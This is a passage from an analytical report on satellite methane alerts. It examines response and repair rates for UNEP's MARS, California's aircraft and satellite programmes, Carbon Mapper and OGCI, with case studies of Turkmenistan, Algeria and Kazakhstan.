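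UNEP describes 12 of the cases from 2025. Five were pipeline leaks, two in Iraq and three in Turkmenistan. In Argentina's Santa Cruz province, three flare pits kept going out because the gas contained too much carbon dioxide, so the operator changed the burners. A fourth release there came from a separator that failed in the cold. The other three cases were a flare that blew out and tanks of oil-based drilling mud, both in Libya, and an attempt to revive a weak well in Yemen.

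MARS may not have caused all of these fixes. The Libyan flare went out in strong wind on 6 June 2025, and the operator relit it after about four hours. Alerts usually take at least a day, so the operator almost certainly relit it before hearing from IMEO. One of the Iraqi pipelines had stopped emitting by September 2024, and the operator later told IMEO that it had dug up and repaired the line.

UNEP describes the total as covering reductions that MARS "facilitated or verified", which is broad enough to include such cases. IMEO asks operators on its feedback form whether they learned of the emissions from the alert. Publishing a tally of the answers would show how many of the 46 repairs began with a satellite alert.

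The total also leaves out some progress, because Irakulis-Loitxate and colleagues do not count temporary or unfinished repairs as full mitigation. At one site in Iraq, the flame keeps going out because the flare stack is damaged, and alerts prompt the operator to relight it while work on a replacement stack continues. Yemen's national oil company has replaced more than 50 leaking valves at a single source and still has many left. An operator may also repair a leak without telling UNEP, and the source then stays among those without a response.

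### A few countries dominate the average

Response rates by country in 2025 ranged from zero to 100%. Baker reports 100% for Argentina, Brazil and Mexico, and UNEP also puts Yemen and Oman near 100%. Baker reports 21% for Turkmenistan and 2% for the United States, which received alerts about 350 sources, more than any other country. The IEA counts nine countries that answered no alerts, although Baker calls the US rate the lowest.

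The global response rate counts every source equally, so countries with many sources affect it most. In October 2025 UNEP reported that alerts about over 900 sources, 88% of those alerted, had gone unanswered. This implies a total of a little over 1,000 sources. On that estimate, the United States would account for about a third of alerted sources but only about seven responses. Without the United States, the global rate would rise from 12% to about 17%.

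The countries that reply to nearly all their alerts have little effect on the global response rate because they have a small share of the alerted sources. In June 2026, ten countries had a response rate of at least 80%, but the global rate was 13%. Even if no other country replied, those ten could have had at most 16% of the alerted sources, because 80% of 16% is about 13%. Based on the 2025 total, that is an average of at most about 17 sources per country per year.

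Counting sources rather than plumes also gives the United States more weight. The American campaign group Earthworks, citing the IEA's *Global Methane Tracker*, says the United States accounts for about 10% of the large oil and gas events that MARS has tracked since 2022. American sources evidently have fewer plumes each than sources elsewhere, so a response rate based on plumes would depend less on whether the United States replied.

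In June 2026 UNEP and Bloomberg Philanthropies announced a programme to help countries raise their response rates to 80% by 2030, and the UN Secretary-General has called on countries to do the same. On the 2025 figures, if the United States stayed at 2% and every other country answered every alert, the global rate would be about 66%. The number of countries that reach 80% can rise much faster than the global rate, because a country with five sources needs only four responses.

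UNEP's latest count of those countries is one lower than expected. It counted ten in June and named four more in November (Azerbaijan, Canada, Iraq and Libya), but gave a total of 13, nine of them at 100%. One of the original ten may have dropped out because response rates are measured over a rolling 12-month period. A country that has answered for four sources out of five is at 80%, and one more unanswered source lowers it to 67%. The November announcement doesn't mention any country dropping out, and the difference could also be a counting error.

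### Why most alerts go unanswered

False alarms are an unlikely explanation. The IEA tells officials that MARS detections are "very rarely wrong", and IMEO raised no false alarms in the blind test in the desert. An alert can still name the wrong company, because IMEO infers the operator from public databases. Some governments have no complete record of who runs which facility, so they may struggle to correct the mistake.

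The IEA puts most emphasis on the lack of a contact person, or focal point. In 2025, nearly a third of sources in countries with a focal point received a response, compared with 2% in the 14 countries that received alerts without having one. The gap suggests that emailing diplomats is a poor way to reach the managers of sites such as compressor stations.

But naming a contact may not explain the whole difference, because governments that name one are probably more willing to reply anyway. Comparing each country's response rate before and after it named a contact would be a better test. Turkmenistan has a contact, and it still left alerts about roughly four-fifths of its sources unanswered in 2025.

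The United States probably also accounts for much of the gap in response rates between countries with and without a focal point. The rate was about a third for countries with one, 2% for countries without and 12% overall, so roughly two-thirds of alerted sources must have been in countries without one. That is possible only if the United States was counted as having no focal point, in which case it had about half of the sources in that group. Yet UNEP's October 2025 list includes it among 25 countries with a federal or national focal point. IEA counted 24 in early 2026, so the United States may have withdrawn or IEA may have classified it differently. Either way, its failure to respond is hard to attribute to the lack of a contact.

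Limited capacity makes repairs harder, but it is a weaker explanation for unanswered alerts. New Energy World quotes UNEP's view that technical barriers cause low response rates in some countries, while others need to give methane more priority. Yemen's national oil company has no methane detectors, but it has investigated and answered every alert after UNEP supplied coordinates for its inspectors. In Kazakhstan, workers found a leaking valve by sight, sound, smell and soap foam. The United States has far more equipment and expertise than either country, but it answered only 2% of its alerts.

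Workload may matter more than equipment. The US total for 2025 averages nearly seven sources a week, and under IEA's guidance each would need a case file, a confirmed operator, a completed form and a check of the answers. A focal point with 17 sources a year could manage these steps alongside other work.

Nobody is obliged to reply to a MARS alert, either. The IEA advises governments to give at least one focal point the power to demand answers from operators, and Argentina shows how this can work. Its provinces own their oil and gas, and one of them, Neuquén, requires a permit to vent gas. After a MARS alert, provincial inspectors found that an operator had released gas unburned, contrary to its first account. They gave the company two days to produce an authorisation and ten days to stop the venting and install a remote igniter for the burn pit. Within weeks, satellite images showed a lit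 flare and no plume.

In Yemen the focal point works inside the national oil company, so the organisation that receives the alert also controls the wells. Both arrangements send the alert to someone who can get an answer from the site. State ownership alone does not ensure a response, as Turkmenistan's rate shows, and it means that the company reports on itself.

Irakulis-Loitxate and colleagues suggest a more innocent reason for the small number of repairs. According to feedback IMEO received, most plumes came from short, permitted events, such as planned maintenance or emergency releases. An alert that arrives days later can't stop a release that lasted an afternoon, but it may help prevent the next one. One OGMP 2.0 member in the Middle East responded to an alert about maintenance emissions by training its staff to avoid similar ones.

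This finding explains why many responses do not lead to a confirmed repair. It does not explain why other alerts go unanswered, because operators could respond by briefly stating that the event was planned and had ended. It also relies on what operators told IMEO about roughly a ninth of the sources, and the inspection in Neuquén shows that such accounts can be wrong. Operators with a permit and a simple explanation may be the most willing to reply, so lasting leaks could be more common among the other eight-ninths.

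### Coal mines and landfills

On 4 May 2026 UNEP announced that MARS would also cover coal and waste. By October 2025 IMEO had already recorded 1,960 plumes from coal and 1,809 from waste, compared with 10,847 from oil and gas. An analysis of the world's 50 largest methane sources, published in April, attributed 22 to coal, 17 to oil and gas and 11 to waste.

Many of these sources, such as mine ventilation shafts and landfills, emit methane by design, so IMEO planned two kinds of alert. It would send rapid alerts, like those for oil and gas, about faults that an operator could fix quickly, such as an unlit flare or a broken gas-capture system. For continuous sources, it would send an update every three months with their detections and estimated emission rates.

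IMEO also published a database of nearly 250 mines that produce coal for steelmaking. According to Eco-Business' *Satellite methane alerts expanded to coal and waste sectors, UNEP announces*, IMEO's experts went through more than 23,000 satellite observations to match plumes with individual mines.

The expansion takes MARS into countries where it has had little contact with governments. Baker reports that 19 of the 22 coal sites in the top 50 are in China, and that the largest source of all is probably a landfill in Chile. A landfill in India is among the top three. None of these countries was on UNEP's list of focal points in October 2025. If UNEP includes coal and waste in the global response rate, the rate could fall even as oil and gas operators reply more often.

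## Do operators repair leaks when regulators or Carbon Mapper tell them?

Operators in California often do. Between 2020 and 2023 the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air pollution regulator, sent oil, gas and landfill operators 245 alerts about methane plumes that aircraft had detected. CARB's *Summary Report of the 2020, 2021, and 2023 Airborne Methane Plume Mapping* (2024) reports that operators responded to 94% of the alerts. In 40% of cases, the operator found a leak it said it hadn't known about and stopped it. Both figures are far higher than those for the UN's alerts, but California regulates these companies closely.

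### What the California flights found

The first flights, from 2016 to 2018, were for research. CARB, the California Energy Commission and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory surveyed nearly 300,000 pieces of equipment and found 564 methane sources.

In June 2022 Carbon Mapper published examples from 44 California facilities where operators took corrective action between 2017 and 2021 after flights had detected methane. It estimated that these actions avoided emissions of 1.2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Follow-up flights had verified only some of the repairs, and the total depends on how long each leak would otherwise have lasted. The examples include only successes, so they can't be used to estimate how often alerts fail to lead to repairs.

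CARB's later campaigns can show whether operators repair leaks when told about them, because CARB recorded the outcome of every alert. For the November 2020 flights, it enrolled volunteer operators who agreed to check any plume at their sites and repair the leak if they could. In 2021 and 2023, it told industry groups that flights were coming but not where, and it alerted every operator it could identify.

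The aircraft flew about 3 km above the ground and could detect sources emitting as little as 5 to 10 kg of methane an hour. CARB usually received the images within one to three days. Its software compared each plume with databases of wells, industrial sites and land parcels, and an analyst then chose the most likely operator. CARB emailed that operator an image of the plume and asked it to inspect the site, repair any leak and report back. On average, the email went out about five days after the first detection.

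The three campaigns detected 502 plumes from 265 sources. CARB combined each source's plumes from the same campaign into one alert, and the 245 alerts went to 75 operators.

In June 2023 CARB also tried the method on dairy farms with digesters, which capture methane from manure for use as fuel. CARB's *Summary Report of Airborne Methane Plume Imaging Studies* (2026) covers 21 alerts to 19 facilities, including two plants that process the gas.

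| Outcome, mainly on the operator's account | Oil and gas (147 alerts) | Landfills (98 alerts) | Dairy digesters (21 alerts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak or fault, since fixed | 58 (39%) | 39 (40%) | 3 (14%) |
| Normal operation | 29 (20%) | 1 (1%) | 5 (24%) |
| Maintenance, construction or testing | 30 (20%) | 37 (38%) | 2 (10%) |
| Operator inspected but found nothing | 28 (19%) | 9 (9%) | 5 (24%) |
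| Operator replied but did not inspect | Not a separate category | Not a separate category | 6 (29%) |
| No response | 2 (1%) | 12 (12%) | 0 |

Operators eventually stopped all 97 of the oil, gas and landfill leaks in the first row. The rate is 100% partly because CARB counted a source as this kind of leak only if the operator could stop it. CARB also relied on operators to say whether they had known about a leak, and an operator that had left a known leak unrepaired would have had little reason to tell CARB.

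In the oil and gas cases from 2020 and 2021, the usual faults were broken relief valves and damaged covers on tanks, and holes or cracks in pipelines. At landfills, gas escaped through cracks in the cover or from damaged collection equipment. In one typical case from June 2023, flights on the 12th and 14th detected about 200 kg of methane an hour coming from a fuel gas line. CARB emailed the operator on the 16th, and the operator found and repaired the leak on the 20th. A flight on the 27th detected no plume.

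When operators found nothing, the source may have stopped emitting before they inspected it, or the plume may have been a false alarm. Intermittent leaks can easily escape notice. On 5 November 2021, for example, a flight detected a plume at an oil tank, but another flight three days later did not. The operator inspected the tank anyway and found a broken hatch that released gas only when pressure built up inside.

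### "Nearly half" or 40%?

Carbon Mapper often cites a higher figure. In Planet's *Carbon Mapper Releases First Emissions Detections from the Tanager-1 Satellite* (2024), it reports that nearly half of the super-emitting events flagged in its regional pilots were fixable and previously unknown to operators. Those pilots included Colorado as well as California, and the figure covers only sources emitting more than 100 kg an hour. Scheehle (2023) also estimated, in slides on CARB's early flights, that operators could stop about 50% of the plumes.

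The denominator may explain some of the difference. The 97 leaks that operators stopped are 40% of all CARB's alerts but half of the 194 alerts for which the operator identified a cause. The proportion also varied by year, at 40% of alerts in 2020, 47% in 2021 and 36% in 2023.

Enrolling volunteers made little difference to the response rate. It was 98% in 2020, when all the operators had agreed in advance to take part, and 95% in 2021 and 92% in 2023, without any enrollment. Replying was still voluntary in those later years because the state's methane rules did not yet cover detections from the air.

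Repairs were quick once the email arrived. In the later two campaigns, the median oil and gas operator inspected the site one day after the email and fixed any leak the same day. The median time from first detection to repair was 8 days for oil and gas and 12 days for landfills.

Landfill operators took a median of 52 days to report what they had done, and some took more than 200. The median for oil and gas operators was 12 days. A count after 30 days, when IMEO publishes its detections, would have missed at least half of the landfill responses, even though many of those operators had already made repairs.

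### Alerts from Tanager-1

Carbon Mapper's first reported success with Tanager-1 was the repair of a large Permian leak in October 2024. According to Holcomb's *Carbon Mapper's Tanager-1 Flags, Mitigates Methane Leak in Permian Gathering Pipeline*, the satellite detected the plume on 9 October over a gathering pipeline, which carries gas from wells to a processing plant. Carbon Mapper told a state agency and the federal government, and they told the operator. The operator repaired the line voluntarily, and Tanager-1 detected no plume when it passed over on 24 October.

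The pass detected no methane plume, which is consistent with the operator's account of a repair. At a steady 7,000 kg an hour, the pipeline would have leaked about 168 tonnes of methane each day between detection and repair.

In August 2025 Carbon Mapper began sending rapid alerts to regulators and operators in selected parts of the United States. Carbon Mapper reports that it sent 60 alerts in the first five months, covering more than 50 sources, and that its work helped confirm mitigation at 10 of them. The confirmation came from state agencies, operators and follow-up observations. According to One Stop ESG, operators or agencies acknowledged the alert and an investigation for another five sources.

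That gives a confirmed mitigation rate of just under 20% of sources, about half the rate from CARB's flights. The comparison is rough, because Carbon Mapper stopped counting after five months and some operators may have repaired leaks later or without reporting it. The ten sources may also overlap with those California announced in November 2025.

### California's Satellite Methane Project

California has followed its aircraft trials with routine satellite monitoring. The state allocated $100 million to buy satellite data, and CARB began receiving detections from Carbon Mapper in May 2025. The satellite Tanager-1 passes over the state four or five times a week and can recheck a source after an alert.

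*From Detection to Mitigation* (Phillips, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how CARB handles each plume. Software matches the plume to a likely source, staff check the match, and the system generates an email to the operator within days of the detection. The email comes with a response form suited to the type of facility. For example, a landfill operator can report a fault in its gas collection system, and an oil company can name the seal on a particular well. The form also asks about repairs, and CARB uses the answers to sort emissions into unintentional, temporary and process emissions.

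In November 2025, six months into the project, CARB's *California's methane satellite helps stop 10 large leaks* reported that operators had fixed ten large leaks at oil and gas sites. In one case, equipment failed at a Kern County oil and gas field in early July, and the operator repaired it within 24 hours of the alert. The announcement doesn't give the total number of alerts, so we can't calculate a repair rate from it.

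CARB's *California Satellite Methane Project Fact Sheet* (2026) extends the results to December. By then, 83 successful scans had covered about 110,000 square kilometres. CARB valued the natural gas saved at more than $800,000 and the climate benefit at more than $3 million. If the ten leaks account for most of the gas, repairing each one saved an average of roughly $80,000, which gives operators a reason to act quickly.

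The oil and gas repairs had the same climate benefit as taking about 19,000 cars off the road for a year, compared with about 18,000 in November's announcement, so most of the benefit came from the first ten repairs. The fact sheet has no equivalent figure for landfills, although landfill operators had fixed about the same proportion of sources after the aircraft alerts.

### Leaks take days to fix, but process emissions can take years

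A company that finds a cracked pipe usually wants to repair it because the leaking gas could be sold. Process emissions, by contrast, come from equipment that is working as designed. In California, some operators traced plumes to tanks and compressors that routinely vent gas within the rules. These operators already knew about the venting before they were alerted, and they had no duty to change anything.

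The Oil and Gas Climate Initiative (OGCI), a group of 12 large oil companies, has found the same difference elsewhere. It hires GHGSat to monitor oil and gas fields and contacts the local operators confidentially, often through member companies that already work with them. In OGCI's first campaign, GHGSat made 175 observations of six areas in Iraq over nine months in 2021 and 2022, and detected methane in four of those areas (OGCI, 2023).

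At one of the Iraqi sites, GHGSat repeatedly detected between 500 and 8,000 kg of methane an hour. The operator changed its routine procedures, and emissions fell below what the satellite could detect within a few months. Another operator sent part of its waste gas to a nearby plant for processing. Other sources needed new equipment, and operators told OGCI that cost was a barrier.

OGCI (2024) reports that in the next campaign, GHGSat watched 18 areas in Algeria, Kazakhstan and Egypt for a year and detected 308 plumes. The team contacted 93% of the operators it had identified. It also identified 26 persistent sources, which GHGSat had detected at least three times in a repeating pattern. Operators confirmed 15 of these on the ground but had stopped only three by October 2023.

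All three were leaks, from a shut-off valve, cooling equipment and a separator. Later satellite images showed no emissions above 100 kg an hour at those sites. Most of the other persistent sources resulted from how the fields operate. Seven were pits where operators burn waste gas and liquids, often incompletely.

In one Algerian field, methane detections rose from two in summer to 21 in winter. Liquid collects in the gas pipes in cold weather, and the operator opens valves to drain it, which also releases methane. After the campaign, the operator was considering a heat exchanger to prevent the problem, but the venting continued.

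Stopping emissions can cost much more than replacing a valve. At a site in Egypt, GHGSat detected 30 plumes from storage tanks, which emitted nearly 500 kg an hour on average. OGCI estimates that equipment to capture the vapour would cost $4 million to $8 million and take about five years to pay for itself. Measuring the emissions, designing the system and buying it would take at least one to two years.

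One operator already knew about six of the sources before the campaign began and had meant to deal with them, so a lack of information was not always the obstacle. OGCI also found that the staff responsible for methane often worked mainly on health and safety and struggled to find time for methane. A low repair rate after a few months can therefore mean that the sources are expensive to fix, even when operators cooperate.

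OGCI has since expanded the work, doubling the number of countries and assets over 18 months, according to Oilfield Technology's *OGCI annual report marks further progress reducing emissions and driving momentum*. On 3 March 2026, OGCI and Carbon Mapper agreed that Carbon Mapper would supply Tanager-1 data for selected regions and OGCI would contact the operators and help them investigate (OGCI, 2026). Carbon Mapper's summary of its work to August 2026 mentions the agreement but no repairs from it.

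### Why these alerts get more answers than the UN's

| Programme | What the rates count | Response | Stopped or mitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARB's aircraft alerts on oil, gas and landfills, 2020–2023 | 245 alerts | 94% | 40%, mainly on operators' accounts |
| Carbon Mapper's direct US alerts, first five months | Over 50 sources | Under 30%, including acknowledgements | Under 20% |
| OGCI in Algeria, Kazakhstan and Egypt, 2022–2023 | 26 persistent sources | 58% confirmed by operators | 12% |
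| MARS, launch to early 2026 | Over 1,500 sources | About 11% | Under 2% |

The CARB and MARS rates measure somewhat different things, but the gap between them is too large for that to explain. Speed accounts for little of the gap, because CARB's average of about five days is within the usual range for MARS. Both CARB and IMEO have feedback forms, but CARB's is tailored to the type of facility, which may make it easier to complete.

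The more important difference is who receives the alert. CARB writes directly to the site's operator, whereas IMEO's alerts usually go through a government official or a diplomat, which adds delay and another point where the alert can get lost.

It can be hard to find the right person to notify about a leak. OGCI had no contact at an Iraqi site, and finding one took more than three months and approaches to at least ten people. CARB could draw on state records of wells and industrial sites, and on help from other agencies and trade groups, but it never identified the operators responsible for 11 plumes detected on the 2021 and 2023 flights.

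The most direct comparison is within the United States, where only 2% of MARS alerts received a response in 2025. Carbon Mapper's alerts, which began that August, led to confirmed mitigation at ten of just over 50 sources within five months. American operators evidently do act on satellite data when it reaches them directly or through a regulator. But Carbon Mapper chose where to send its alerts and may have picked states whose agencies were willing to help.

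CARB also has authority over the companies it contacts, including those that replied voluntarily, because it regulates them under other methane rules. California has since begun requiring oil and gas operators to investigate satellite detections.

The dairy results suggest that a familiar regulator isn't enough by itself to get leaks repaired. CARB knew the operators and asked them to inspect their sites, but the state has no rules for the diffuse methane sources common on dairy farms. In six of the 21 cases, the operator declined to inspect and suggested the plume came from somewhere other than the digester. The difference may also reflect the technology, because open manure ponds can produce plumes that a digester operator can't fix.

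In June 2026 Carbon Mapper and IMEO announced an agreement to add Tanager-1 data to MARS. This could help separate the effect of the data from the effect of who sends the alert. If alerts based on Tanager-1 images still get few responses, poor data will be an even less likely explanation.

### How selection affects the rates

CARB sent alerts only when it had a good image and could tell who ran the site. In 2021 and 2023 it also chose flight areas partly because operators there had volunteered in 2020. That choice could have raised the response rate even among companies that had never volunteered. For the dairy trial, CARB contacted only farms with digesters, since they were more likely to have something to repair.

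OGCI likewise chose countries partly by how feasible it would be to work with operators there, so its 93% contact rate is little evidence of how often operators could be reached where its members have no local partners. But it also looked for areas with large past emissions, so the sites it found probably had more equipment that was too old or badly designed for a quick repair to fix.

Operators would have found some of the Californian leaks without the flights. In 2021 CARB asked oil and gas operators whether their routine inspections would have caught the leaks. They answered for 19 leaks and said inspections would have missed four because the equipment was exempt. For the rest, the alert may mainly have sped up the repair. An earlier repair still reduces emissions, but by less than repairing a leak that would otherwise have continued indefinitely.

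The aircraft results may not carry over to satellites either, because the aircraft could detect leaks a tenth the size of the smallest Tanager-1 can find. CARB's 40% therefore includes many small faults that would not trigger a satellite alert. EDF cites a study in which sources emitting less than 100 kg an hour produce over 80% of the oil and gas methane in California's San Joaquin basin.

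## What did state-owned producers in Turkmenistan, Algeria and Kazakhstan do?

By the end of August 2026, UNEP had confirmed that operators had stopped eight large methane sources each in Turkmenistan and Kazakhstan. In Algeria, a leak that may have lasted 25 years ended in October 2024. Many more sources remain, and published trends for Turkmenistan suggest that emissions are rising. California's regulator has authority over the companies it alerts. Turkmenistan and Algeria own their main producers, so the government that receives an alert can in principle order the repair. Kazakhstan is a weaker test of state ownership because a private company ran the site of the country's largest leak.

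### Turkmenistan's unlit flares

Turkmenistan's Caspian coast is one of the world's largest methane hotspots. Irakulis-Loitxate, Guanter and colleagues (2022), in *Satellites Detect Abatable Super-Emissions in One of the World’s Largest Methane Hotspot*, searched about 21,500 square kilometres of it for sources active between January 2017 and November 2020. They used TROPOMI to find the worst areas, 13 images from finer instruments to find individual sources, and Sentinel-2 to see how often each source emitted. The desert is bright and even, so Sentinel-2 could detect releases as small as about 1,800 kg an hour.

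Of the 29 sources found, 24 were unlit flares. Two more were pipeline leaks, one of which lasted over a year, and the other three were probably leaks as well. The highest emission rate measured was 19,600 kg of methane an hour. Older Landsat images show similar releases in the same fields as early as 1987.

Most of these fields mainly produce oil, and the operators burn or vent the gas that comes up with it. Flaring in the fields fell by more than 90% between 2012 and 2020. At least nine of the sources flared gas at first and later vented it. A monitor that tracked only flames would have recorded an improvement while the methane problem got worse. Irakulis-Loitxate and colleagues warn against penalising flaring without also controlling venting, although they don't show that any operator put out a flame to avoid a penalty.

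Two state companies directly managed every field where the team detected emissions. The team found none at the fields of five foreign companies. State management may be the reason, but the sources were concentrated in some of the oldest fields, so the age of the equipment could explain at least part of the difference. A lack of rules doesn't explain the difference, because Turkmen law already banned continuous flaring and venting.

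One source in the Korpeje field stopped emitting in May 2019, immediately after another research team submitted a paper that described it. It was emitting again by September. The timing suggests that someone passed on the finding, but the cause is unknown.

### From press reports to the first repairs

Turkmenistan's leaks became widely known in March 2023, when the Guardian reported, using Kayrros data, that the country had more super-emitter events in 2022 than any other. The largest released 427 tonnes of methane an hour near a pipeline on the Caspian coast, according to bne IntelliNews' *Turkmenistan undisputed heavyweight champion of the world for methane emissions*. In May the Guardian reported that methane from the country's two main fossil fuel fields caused more warming in 2022 than all of Britain's carbon emissions.

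The government reacted within weeks, according to e-mc2.gr's *Turkmenistan moves towards plugging massive methane leaks*. In late May President Serdar Berdimuhamedov spoke to John Kerry, then the US climate envoy, about possible funding and expertise. On 2 June he set up a government commission on methane, and on 10 June he approved a plan for 2023 and 2024 that included working with IMEO. In December Turkmenistan joined the Global Methane Pledge, a voluntary agreement to cut global human-caused methane emissions by 30% between 2020 and 2030.

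The first two confirmed repairs came in November 2024, 20 months after the first Guardian article. The Times of Central Asia's *Turkmenistan Methane Emissions Under Scrutiny After 192 UN Alerts* (2026) lists two more in February 2026 at Dauletabad, one of the country's largest gas fields, and the most recent in March in Lebap province. Carrington's *‘Breakthrough’ as Turkmenistan starts fixing ‘mindboggling’ methane mega-leaks* (2026) brought the eight cases to public attention in August.

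UNEP told the Azerbaijani news agency Trend that the faults included corroded gas lines, unlit flares at gas wells and damaged wells. It also said that later high-resolution images showed no new emissions at the eight sources. Trend's *Serdar Berdimuhamedov’s gas strategy extends from exports to methane efficiency* reports that the sources had released more than 27,000 tonnes of methane before the repairs.

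The 27,000 tonnes equal about 0.5% of the 5.5 million tonnes that the IEA estimates Turkmenistan's energy facilities emitted in 2024. If the sources released them over several years, their share of annual emissions was smaller. Meghan Demeter, who manages MARS, called the repairs a breakthrough in documented action but "not yet a breakthrough in the overall magnitude of emissions".

### Have Turkmenistan's emissions fallen?

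The trend studies stop in 2023 or 2024, so they can't show what effect the repairs had, but they all found that emissions were rising before then. In the study of the west coast, Sentinel-2 detected 250 plumes in 2017, 161 in 2018, 194 in 2019 and 339 in the first 11 months of 2020. The increase after 2018 remained when the team adjusted for cloud cover.

*Satellite Insights into methane Super-Emitters* (He, Gong and colleagues, 2025) examined the next few years on the same coast. The Times of Central Asia reports that super-emitter activity there grew by about 8% a year from 2020 to 2023. Total methane emissions grew by about 7% a year, roughly in line with gas production, so the region emitted about as much methane per unit of gas as before. The IEA estimates that emissions from super-emitter events across the whole country grew by more than 15% a year over the same period. Kayrros (2025)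 lists Turkmenistan among the countries whose emissions had rebounded or continued to rise.

Counts from 2025 and 2026 are hard to compare with these because more satellites now monitor methane, but they show that very large sources remain. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) used Carbon Mapper's data to rank the 25 most intense oil and gas plumes of 2025, and 15 of the sites were on Turkmenistan's Caspian side. The top site, near Esenguly, averaged 10.5 tonnes an hour, as Baker reports in *Turkmenistan remains ‘hotspot’ for methane emissions, according to satellite data*. At that rate, the site would release as much methane in 107 days of continuous emissions as all eight repaired sources had. The UCLA researchers believe that a state company, either Türkmengaz or Türkmennebit, almost certainly runs each of the 15 sites.

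In October 2025 Muhammetberdi Byashiev, who heads environmental protection at Türkmengaz, told state media that the company was repairing leaks within two to three days. bne IntelliNews' *Data on super-polluting plumes show Turkmenistan’s joining of Global Methane Pledge* (2026) compares this claim with the satellite data. The claim may be true of small leaks that staff find themselves, but it can't be true of the largest sources in general, since the plumes near Esenguly reached 18 tonnes of methane an hour that December.

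Turkmenistan received 192 alerts in the year to August 2026. *Turkmenistan starts plugging its methane mega-leaks* (Aris, 2026) reports that the country answered about 20% of them. Its response rate for 2025 was almost the same, so the repairs do not seem to reflect a general change in how the country handles alerts. In UNEP's summary of the largest plumes of August 2026, a Turkmen gas disposal facility had the second-highest estimated annual emissions in the world.

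### Algeria's decades-old leak

In 2024 IMEO's analysts traced a methane plume to an oil well at Hassi Messaoud, Algeria's oldest and largest oil field. In older images, they found methane at the site in 2013, using Landsat-8, and signs of it in January 1999, using a less sensitive satellite. Every good image contained a plume, so UNEP's *Satellite Data to Methane Action* concludes that the well had very probably leaked continuously. It estimates the leak at 27,500 tonnes a year, or roughly 3,100 kg an hour.

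IMEO sent several alerts to the Algerian government during 2024. In September it ran a methane training course in Algeria, where its staff raised the leak directly with officials and company representatives. An image from 7 October still showed a plume, but one from 14 October did not, and later images from several satellites confirmed that the large release had ended. Satellites can detect leaks down to about 500 kg an hour in that desert, so the leak shrank by at least 84%. A leak just below that limit could release over 4,000 tonnes a year.

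Scientists had already described the leak in published research, as UNEP acknowledges in *Technology helping reduce methane emissions, but more action needed*, but publication evidently wasn't enough to get it fixed. The alerts earlier in 2024 didn't stop it either, but it ended within weeks of the September meetings. This sequence supports the idea that someone has to reach the right people, although Algeria may have planned the work before the course.

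UNEP's account doesn't explain the leak's cause, describe the repair or name the well's operator, although IMEO discussed methane with Sonatrach, the national oil company, throughout the year. Aris mentions an Algerian leak that lasted nearly 40 years because of a faulty flare. Either that is a second repair or one of the two accounts is wrong about the leak's age and cause.

The description resembles a different site, at Hassi R'Mel, Algeria's largest gas field. In 2022 Unearthed, Greenpeace's journalism unit, published a satellite study of a compressor plant there that pumps gas towards Europe. According to Nature World News (2022), the plant had released methane regularly since at least 1984, probably from a flare pit. Morocco World News (2022) reported that methane was visible on 188 (49%) of the 384 days with good images between 2017 and March 2022.

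Toufik Hakkar, then Sonatrach's chief executive, replied that the company had worked hard to reduce emissions and that official figures were lower than those published elsewhere. The company therefore disputed the size of the problem even when outsiders had identified the plant. Official figures are weak evidence against a satellite image because they often don't come from measurements.

Some Algerian leaks are much briefer. In January 2020 Dutch researchers traced a plume over 200 km long to another well near Hassi Messaoud. ESA's *A three tiered approach for methane detection* (2023) reports that the leak lasted six days.

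Repairing one well leaves most of Algeria's large sources in place. In *Characterization of Algerian Oil and Gas Methane Emission Point Sources from Satellites*, Raunak, Irakulis-Loitxate and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 150 sources that IMEO had detected in 2024 and 2025, including flares, pipelines and gas disposal sites. That count leaves out some methane from flares, because Sentinel-2 and similar satellites can detect it only when the flare is unlit. Flames and smoke spoil the measurement. If an operator relights a flare, the plume disappears from these images even if the flare still releases some methane because it burns badly.

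### Kazakhstan's largest leak came from a private company

On 9 June 2023, gas and water burst out of well 303 in the Karaturun East field in western Kazakhstan while a crew was lifting a drilling tool. The gas caught fire, and the crater that formed made the fire harder to fight. It burned until 25 December. The well belonged to Buzachi Neft. The Independent's *Oil giant fined just $780,000 after ‘one of world’s biggest ever’ methane* describes Buzachi Neft as a private oil company.

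TROPOMI captured a large plume 17 days after the blowout. A team led by Luis Guanter of the Polytechnic University of Valencia then combined its data with images from higher-resolution satellites, including GHGSat's. *Study detects the largest methane leak ever recorded in an oil well* (2024) announced the result. The team's first estimate, which the BBC published in February 2024, was 127,000 tonnes. Vlast (2024), a Kazakh news site, gives the peer-reviewed figure as 134,000 tonnes. The researchers thought that only the 2022 sabotage of the Nord Stream pipelines, at 420,000 to 490,000 tonnes, might have released more in a single event. The Algerian well may have leaked for 25 years, and it would have needed less than five to match Karaturun's total.

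Kayrros estimated a higher rate from its own images, 35 to 107 tonnes an hour. A total of 134,000 tonnes over 200 days averages about 28 tonnes an hour, and even Kayrros's lowest rate would add up to about 168,000 tonnes if it had lasted for the whole fire. The figures could still be compatible if the flow varied and Kayrros had images from some of the worst days.

Buzachi Neft denied that a "substantial amount" of methane had escaped, as e-mc2.gr's *Kazakhstan* reports. Deputy minister Aliyev defended this view at a government briefing. He said the gas had burned in line with safety procedures, so it was not quite accurate to speak of a release of pure methane, according to Interfax's *Kazakh oil producer Buzachi Neft fined $1.1 mln for pollution*.

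Some of the gas must have escaped the fire, because the satellites measured methane in the air downwind. Kazinform's *Buzachi Neft to face fine of KZT350mln over major methane leak* reports that the region's ecology department also measured excessive methane in the air during its investigation. This is strong evidence against a denial that methane leaked, but air samples near the well can't confirm a total of 134,000 tonnes. The satellite estimates are the only published evidence for that figure.

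The authorities found violations of environmental law. They announced a fine about a week after the BBC published the estimate, according to the BBC's *Company fined over massive Kazakhstan methane leak*. Publicity may have sped up the announcement, but the ecology department was already investigating. Aliyev said the fine was more than 500 million tenge, while most reports put it between 350 and 362 million, or about $770,000.

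Orda's *Buzachi Neft Began Paying 2.2 Billion Tenge Fine for Massive Methane Leak* reports that the company paid the 362 million tenge fine in full. In September 2024 a court also ordered it to pay more than 2.2 billion tenge in damages, which it began paying that December in instalments agreed with the energy ministry. The two sums total roughly $5.4 million at the exchange rate of the first fine, or $41 per tonne of methane in the peer-reviewed estimate. That is about 50 cents per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, based on methane's warming effect over 20 years.

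The Karaturun blowout provides little evidence about whether alerts lead to repairs. The company and the government knew about it from the first day, and it lasted for months because the well was hard to control. The satellites mainly showed outsiders how much methane had escaped.

### Kazakhstan's repairs since the blowout

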